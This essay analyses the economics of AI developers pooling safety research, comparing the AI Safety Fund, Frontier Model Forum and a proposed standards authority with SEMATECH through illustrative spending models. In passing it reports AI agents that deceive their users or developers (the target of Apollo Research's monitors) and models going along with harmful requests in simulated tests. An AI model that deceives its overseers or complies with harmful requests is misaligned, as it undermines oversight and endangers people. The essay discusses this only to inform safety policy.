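The AI Safety Fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round of grants and just over $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in late 2025, so the average grant rose from about $330,000 to $470,000. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the second group was chosen from more than 100 proposals. It includes universities such as Caltech and Toronto and specialist organisations such as Apollo Research, which is building monitors to detect AI agents that deceive their users or developers. The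 Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles to safety research.

The results are available well beyond the companies that paid. In the first round, SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which uses 322 questions with images to test whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use it. Another recipient, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts to test whether models could help with bacterial weapons, but is withholding them until reviewers have checked whether publishing them would be dangerous. SEMATECH also restricted access to its early results, but to give its members a commercial lead.

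Google DeepMind and Schmidt Sciences have also backed a 2026 fund of up to $10 million for research on the risks that arise when many AI systems interact (multi-agent safety). These grant programmes resemble SEMATECH's later contracts with equipment makers, because in both, competitors jointly pay outsiders for work they can all use. Unlike chip makers, who had to buy the improved machines to benefit from them, AI developers can often use published safety tests for free.

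### Tests of each other's models

In mid-2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and they published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models so the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

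The two companies pooled access to their models and the use of their tests, but not money. Each paid its own staff, and both published their findings. Building a good test can take months, but running it on another model costs comparatively little, so an exchange gives each company a second set of tests for much less than building one would cost. It also exposes faults that a company's own tests miss. For example, Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to go along with harmful requests in simulated settings. The companies called the exercise a pilot, and it involved only two of the Forum's six members.

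### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now want shared rules as well. The idea comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 proposed a body to test the most powerful models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers under government supervision and is funded by them. The new body's board would have an independent majority. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, but passing the tests could later become a condition of selling a model in the United States.

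OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. There is no reliable report that it has launched since.

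The three companies had wanted federal oversight, but Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They are now going ahead anyway, so the new body would lack the government supervision that FINRA has. Nobody has said how it would enforce its rules.

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese article by 李 based on The Information's report, gives the fullest account of the authority's proposed functions. The authority would support third-party tests before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how developers should keep their voluntary promises, and certify outside auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. CAISI, a US government centre, already does some of this testing,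 but some members of the group doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up. Membership was also unsettled. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though their models could come under the rules if they became capable enough.

The cost of a joint body will depend largely on whether it does testing. A body that only writes standards could run on a budget like the Forum's. Hassabis wrote that his proposed body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to hire top technical staff and pay for large-scale computing. If the companies accept that, the body would be their first joint organisation with technical resources at all comparable to SEMATECH's.

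Governments have mostly encouraged voluntary arrangements so far. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that it is not legally enforceable. Tam's *United States*, a summary of American rules on frontier AI, treats the accord as part of the administration's preference for industry-led safeguards. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers to help developers work out common practices but does not seek to impose any. The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, formed in July 2026 to promote safety and security, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026).

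### The charge of forming a cartel

In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs rules, but objected to a few companies deciding what the rules are and who may help write them. His worry has some basis, because rules that cost every developer the same amount burden small ones more.

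Antitrust law protects joint research better than joint rule-making. The National Cooperative Research Act, which helped make SEMATECH possible, limits the liability of companies in a registered research venture. In 2004 Congress extended this protection to organisations that develop standards, but not to the companies that take part in them. To qualify, an organisation must have open procedures that balance different interests, and a body controlled by three developers might struggle to show that it does.

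None of these arrangements is a research cartel in the economic sense, because none sets its members' research budgets. An agreement to slow AI development would come much closer to being one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace on 12 September, and Hassabis, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. If competitors made a binding agreement to slow down, they would jointly limit the research each does in its own laboratories, which SEMATECH never did. They would be limiting work on more capable models, though, and might spend more on safety.

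### The arrangements beside SEMATECH

The table compares SEMATECH's original terms with those of the two AI bodies that already collect money. It leaves out the planned standards authority because its founders have not settled most of its terms.

| | SEMATECH | Frontier Model Forum | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dues | 1% of chip sales, from $1 million to $15 million a year | Fees, averaging at most about $500,000 a year | Donations of $12 million in total, including philanthropists' money |
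| Public match | About half the budget | None | None |
| Shared staff | About 220 engineers on loan | Members' experts join working groups | None; the Forum manages the grants |
| Shared facility | Plant in Austin | None | None |
| Exit terms | Two years' notice | Commitment of at least three years on joining | No continuing membership |
| Who receives contracts | Mainly equipment makers by 1991 | The Forum mainly produces its own guidance | Universities, non-profits and specialist companies |

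SEMATECH's members received a public match that could replace some of their own spending. The Forum's members have no such subsidy, although philanthropists' contributions to the AI Safety Fund could have a similar effect on a very small scale.

Leaders of AI companies have also proposed bodies modelled on regulators, whereas SEMATECH was a research organisation. Hassabis used FINRA as his template, and Amodei argued in June 2026 for a federal agency, like the one that oversees aviation, that could block unsafe models. Neither plan would give developers a joint laboratory or require them to pay a fixed share of sales towards safety research.

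### Missing figures on safety spending

No comparable series of figures shows what each AI developer spends on safety research. Irwin and Klenow could study SEMATECH because listed American companies report their total research spending every year. Those companies do not have to report how much of that spending goes to safety, and private companies need not publish accounts.

A developer's total research spending is too broad a measure to show the effect of pooling safety work. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research, including $300 million on safety, and joint work lets it cut the safety budget by $50 million. Its safety spending falls by 17%, but its total research spending falls by only 0.5%, too little to distinguish from ordinary changes in its plans.

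Developers would also have to agree on what counts as safety spending. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer, but is also part of preparing it for sale. Much of the cost of safety research is computing time, which one company might value at what it paid for the chips and another at what it could have charged customers. Some developers have announced targets, which do not show what they actually spent. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on controlling very capable AI, but it dissolved the team in 2024.

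New laws will not soon provide the missing data on spending. Tam reports that since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but this does not give economists a record of their budgets. The Forum could collect budget figures, since it already asks members for evidence that they support safety research. It would also need figures from before 2023 to show what its founders spent before they began to cooperate. Even then, economists would have few similar companies outside the Forum to compare the founders with.

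## Whether pooling would raise or cut spending on AI safety

If AI developers pooled some of their safety research, they could spend less and know as much as before, or spend the same and know more. Nobody has the data to show which they would do, but a simple example based on Irwin and Klenow's equation for effective research helps show what it depends on. As before, θ is the number of dollars of in-house research that one pooled dollar replaces.

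### An illustrative pool of five developers

Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each spend $100 million a year on safety research, then agree to pay $10 million each into a $50 million pool. If θ is 0.8, the pool's research is worth $40 million to each of them.

A developer that wants only as much effective research as before can cut its in-house work to $60 million. With $10 million in dues, it spends $70 million. If all five developers do this, their total spending falls from $500 million to $350 million. A developer that must keep its total spending at $100 million has $90 million for in-house work after dues, so its effective research rises to $130 million.

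Both results depend heavily on θ, as the table shows (in millions of dollars).

| θ | Value of the pool to each member | Total spending by all five, if effective research stays at 100 each | Effective research per member, if spending stays at 100 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 525 | 95 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 500 | 100 |
| 0.32 | 16 | 470 | 106 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 350 | 130 |

A θ of 0.8 is optimistic. Irwin and Klenow's typical estimate implies a θ of 0.32 for the average SEMATECH member in their sample, and even that was hard to believe. Safety research may be easier to share than chip manufacturing, because a developer can copy a test or a training method as a file, while a chip maker had to adapt a new process to its own factory. But developers' models and software also differ, so some shared methods would need a lot of rework.

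The pool can also replace only work that members already do. Suppose it builds tests for dangerous capabilities, and each developer had been spending $25 million of its $100 million on such tests. Each can cut that $25 million but nothing else, so its spending falls to $85 million and its effective research rises to $115 million. If none of them had been building such tests, they would pay their dues on top of their existing budgets, and their combined spending would rise to $550 million, as the commitment hypothesis predicts.

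### Why a cut could matter more than in chips

Irwin and Klenow considered the fall in SEMATECH members' research spending efficient because, on their assumptions, members lost no useful research. That reasoning applies to AI safety only if developers were doing enough safety research before pooling.

A chip maker that does too little research mostly hurts itself, because its chips cost more to make and it loses customers, but an AI developer that does too little safety research can harm people who never dealt with it. Suppose a developer has $5 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million a year, but the developer cannot lose more than its $5 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year, and it would pay no more than that to remove the risk.

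According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly survive a $20 billion claim, about the most that commercial insurers could cover, but many start-ups could not. Even a rich company avoids paying if nobody can trace the harm back to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, warns that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Even the largest developers are therefore likely to do too little safety research when left to themselves.

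Suppose each developer in the example would do $130 million of effective research if it counted outsiders' losses as its own. The pool would let it reach that amount without spending more. But the pool doesn't make it care more about outsiders, so it may stay at $100 million and keep the $30 million it saves. Outsiders would then be no worse off than before, as long as the developer has judged θ correctly and does not take more risks elsewhere.

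An AI developer could easily misjudge θ. If the true value is 0.4 and the developer has cut its in-house work to $60 million, it has only $80 million of effective research. A chip maker would probably notice such a mistake when fewer of its chips worked, but an AI developer might not notice until a serious accident, because the worst failures are rare.

The savings could also go to research on more capable models. The money alone would make little difference, since $30 million is 0.3% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion a year on research. A greater concern is that developers may move faster once they feel safer. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers that race to reach very advanced AI first while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each developer takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed creates.

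In the baseline of Gan's model, developers put half of their computing power into capability research and 5% into safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If each unit of safety research became 25% more productive and developers kept the same speed, that chance would fall to 63%. But the developers respond by raising the share they put into capability research to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tested, faster racing cancelled 26% to 34% of the gain in safety. A successful pool would have a similar effect to this rise in productivity, because it would give each developer more useful safety research for its money.

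In this model, pooling still makes AI safer, but by less than it first appears. The numbers depend on a very pessimistic starting point of 75%, which Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. Gan also fixes how much safety research developers do, so the model cannot show whether they would cut it after joining a pool.

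Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study when profit-seeking companies would hold back AI research without government intervention. They find that companies cannot sustain permanent joint restraint when the danger is low. If that is right, safety research that made accidents less likely could also remove the fear that had kept developers cautious.

### Where the savings could go instead

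Developers might put the savings back into safety. In the example, a developer that kept its safety budget fixed would end up with $130 million of effective research. Three SEMATECH members said they had kept their research budgets fixed, but those budgets covered all research. An AI developer could keep its total budget fixed while moving money out of safety.

Some developers also have reasons beyond profit to do safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that the three leading AI companies were each founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and that the values of their leaders and staff may lead them to do more safety research than their commercial interests would suggest. Such a company might do more safety research if it became cheaper. Competition works against this, because a developer that delays a release for extra testing can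 lose customers to a less careful rival, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

Pooling can also help developers that would have done little on their own. Suppose one of the five had been spending only $20 million on safety. If it closed its own safety programme and paid its $10 million in dues, it would receive $40 million of useful research, doubling its effective research for half the spending. If an accident at any developer can harm the public, this improvement at the weakest developer may be worth more than the savings at the other four.

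Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, similarly argues that sharing safety methods would avoid redundant work and raise the minimum standard across the industry, and that pooled computing power would help smaller developers test their models. But a developer that closed its safety programme would have nobody left to apply the pool's results. Sakakibara's work on Japanese consortia suggests that companies need their own researchers to use other people's research, so θ for this developer would probably be well below 0.8.

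### Research that helps rivals and research that wins customers

"Safety research" covers work with very different spillovers, and pooling is likely to affect spending on each kind differently. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, joint budgets raise spending only when spillovers are high.

Published methods have high spillovers. Suppose a test for dangerous capabilities costs $10 million to develop and is worth $4 million to each of five developers. None would pay for it alone. If each commits to paying $2 million, together they get $20 million of benefits for $10 million, and spending on the test rises from zero to $10 million. Trout argues that developers neglect research on catastrophic risks partly because it has large fixed costs and much of the benefit goes to competitors.

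A joint budget for product reliability, by contrast, could cut spending at customers' expense. Developers already compete on reliability because a chatbot that invents fewer facts attracts customers. Suppose an improvement costs $50 million and would bring a developer $80 million in profit, of which $60 million comes from customers it takes from rivals. If every developer makes the improvement, none takes customers from the others, and each gains only the remaining $20 million. Each would have been $30 million better off if they had all agreed not to make it.

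*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company supplies a language model and several others build competing products on it. In that market, the competing companies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, so they would spend less if they set their budgets together to maximise it. The supplier may invest too little because it does not receive the full benefit of making its model safer.

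There is some evidence that developers neglect research on catastrophic risks in particular. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted society to give safety research more priority. When the question also listed everyday problems such as biased decisions as examples of safety research, about as many wanted more priority, but fewer wanted "much more". This is weak evidence of too little spending, because the experts stated their priorities and did not compare budgets.

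Some safety work is valuable to rivals but dangerous to publish. For example, publishing some research on how models resist attacks could teach attackers to defeat the defences. A pool could share such work among its members without making it public. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* notes that research on interpretability, which examines how a model works internally, is relatively safe to publish. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international conference of AI scientists, identifies some safety research that developers would want to share widely out of self-interest.

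Sharing results without a joint budget could cut spending on AI safety, because each developer would wait for the others to pay for the research, as firms do in the model of Kamien and colleagues. In Gan's model of capabilities research, if every developer published its findings at once, they would all slow down because none could get ahead. That slowdown makes AI safer in the model, but the same loss of incentive would be harmful in safety research. Developers that agreed to share their safety results would therefore also need to agree on how much each must spend.

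Developers that set a joint budget to maximise their combined profit would count the benefits to each other, but not the harm that their failures do to everyone else. They would probably spend more on published methods than they do separately, but still too little.

### What duplicated attempts are worth

When nobody knows how to solve a problem, separate attempts raise the chance that somebody will. The equation for effective research omits this benefit because it counts duplicated work as waste.

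Suppose five developers each work on the same safety problem, and each has a 30% chance of solving it. If their chances are independent, the probability that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so there is about an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. A single pooled attempt with better staff and equipment might have a 50% chance. Replacing the five attempts with that one would save money but lower the chance that anybody solves the problem from about 83% to 50%.

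If the successful developer keeps its solution secret, however, the other four remain unsafe. The table shows how much this matters.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one developer has a solution | Chance that all five have one |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate attempts, results kept secret | 83% | 0.2% |
| Five separate attempts, results shared | 83% | 83% |
| One pooled attempt with a 50% chance | 50% | 50% |
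| Three teams paid by the pool, each with a 30% chance | 66% | 66% |

If one unsafe model is enough to cause a disaster, even a single pooled attempt at making models safe is far better than five secret ones. Separate attempts with shared results are better still, and a pool can get much of that benefit by paying several teams to try different approaches.

The 83% figure also depends on the five attempts failing independently. Developers build their models in similar ways and read the same papers, so they may make the same mistake. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the approach they all use cannot work, and otherwise each attempt has a 60% chance of success. Each attempt still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only 49%, no better than that of the pooled attempt. Duplication is therefore valuable only when teams try different things rather than repeat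 the same experiment.

Felstead expects joint tests to catch problems that an individual developer would overlook. They would if developers combined their existing tests. But if developers all replaced their own tests with a single common one, they would all miss whatever that test missed.

### Terms for a safety pool

SEMATECH's rules on dues, public money, staff and contracts are a useful starting point for designing a safety pool. Nobody has run a safety pool on this scale, so we can only infer whether the rules would work for AI developers.

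**Minimum dues.** If contributions to the five-developer pool were voluntary, each developer would do best to pay nothing. A dollar paid into the pool gives the contributor 80 cents of useful research, compared with a full dollar's worth if spent in-house, even though the pooled dollar is worth $4 to the five developers together. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same temptation to rely on other companies' safety spending.

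Fixed dues solve this problem among members but do not make anybody join. Suppose four developers join and publish their results. The fifth can use $32 million of their research for free, so it needs to spend only $68 million to keep its effective research at $100 million. If it joined, it would have to spend $70 million. Meta may well prefer to stay out. Its head, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

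SEMATECH attracted members partly by giving them early access to new equipment. A safety pool should not copy this, because withholding a safety method from outsiders would expose the public to the outsiders' less safe models. It should also avoid SEMATECH's minimum and maximum dues, which favoured large firms. 李 reports fears that the standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could shut out some competitors, especially developers of open models. High minimum dues would add to those fears.

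SEMATECH let members cut their own research freely. A safety pool could require each member to keep spending at least $90 million in-house, which would raise its effective research to $130 million but remove the $30 million saving that might have persuaded it to join. With a compromise minimum of $75 million, each member would save $15 million and have $115 million of effective research.

AI companies' budgets are growing so fast that a spending floor set in dollars would soon be too low. A percentage of total research spending would work better, though members could still meet it by relabelling ordinary product work as safety research. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that companies cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement, and the same is probably true of a promise to maintain spending.

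Competition law affects how the pool could check its members' safety spending. Felstead thinks the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the current version of the law that helped SEMATECH, would probably cover joint work on safety tests. Courts would then weigh the benefits of the work against any harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. But the Act does not protect competitors that exchange information about their costs unless the joint work reasonably requires the exchange. To avoid such an exchange, an outside auditor could inspect each member's safety budget and tell the others only whether that member had met the spending floor. Members could not agree to keep prices high to pay for safety. Felstead says courts could treat such an agreement as price fixing.

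If the government matched the dues in full, the pool would have $100 million and be worth $80 million to each member. Without a floor, a developer that kept its effective research at $100 million would cut its in-house work to $20 million. The five developers' own spending would total $150 million, compared with $350 million without the match, so the government's $50 million would displace $200 million of private money. With a floor of $90 million, the same match would raise each member's effective research to $170 million.

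The match would also make joining worthwhile. Each dollar of dues would bring a member $1.60 of useful research, more than it could get by spending the dollar in-house. Flamm and Wang similarly note that matching funds could in effect push SEMATECH's spillover rate above 1. A developer that stayed out of the matched pool would have to spend $36 million to keep its effective research at $100 million, compared with $30 million if it joined. A match and a floor therefore work best together, because the match attracts members and the floor stops them from using public money to replace their own spending.

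Safety researchers on loan to the pool could take what they learned back to their own companies, like the engineers whom members lent to SEMATECH. They would know how to apply the pool's methods to their company's models, which would raise θ. But a developer that lent ten of its 50 safety researchers would lose a fifth of its in-house team, so the pool should count their salaries towards the developer's dues and not towards its floor. Felstead warns that safety work can expose commercial secrets such as release dates, so researchers on loan would also need rules about what they could discuss.

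Contracts with outside evaluators are among the most likely ways for a pool to raise total safety spending. Organisations that test AI models can use what they learn from one developer's model when they test another's. Their work therefore has high spillovers, like that of SEMATECH's equipment makers, and it would replace only some of the testing that developers do themselves.

Evaluators have a conflict of interest that equipment makers did not have. A chip maker wanted to know if a machine was faulty, but an AI developer may prefer not to hear that its model is unsafe just before release. An evaluator that depends on one developer for its income risks losing that income if it reports bad news. If the pool pays the evaluator instead, no single developer can cut off the money, although the members together still could. Matching public funds would make the evaluator less dependent on the members.

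Evaluators also need access to the models. OpenAI and Anthropic tested only public versions of each other's models, which Felstead sees as a possible weakness. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access equivalent to its own employees', according to ETV Bharat. A pool could make such access a condition of membership. It should also pay more than one evaluator. With only one, members would have no alternative if it closed, as GCA did despite SEMATECH's support, and no second opinion if it overlooked a danger.
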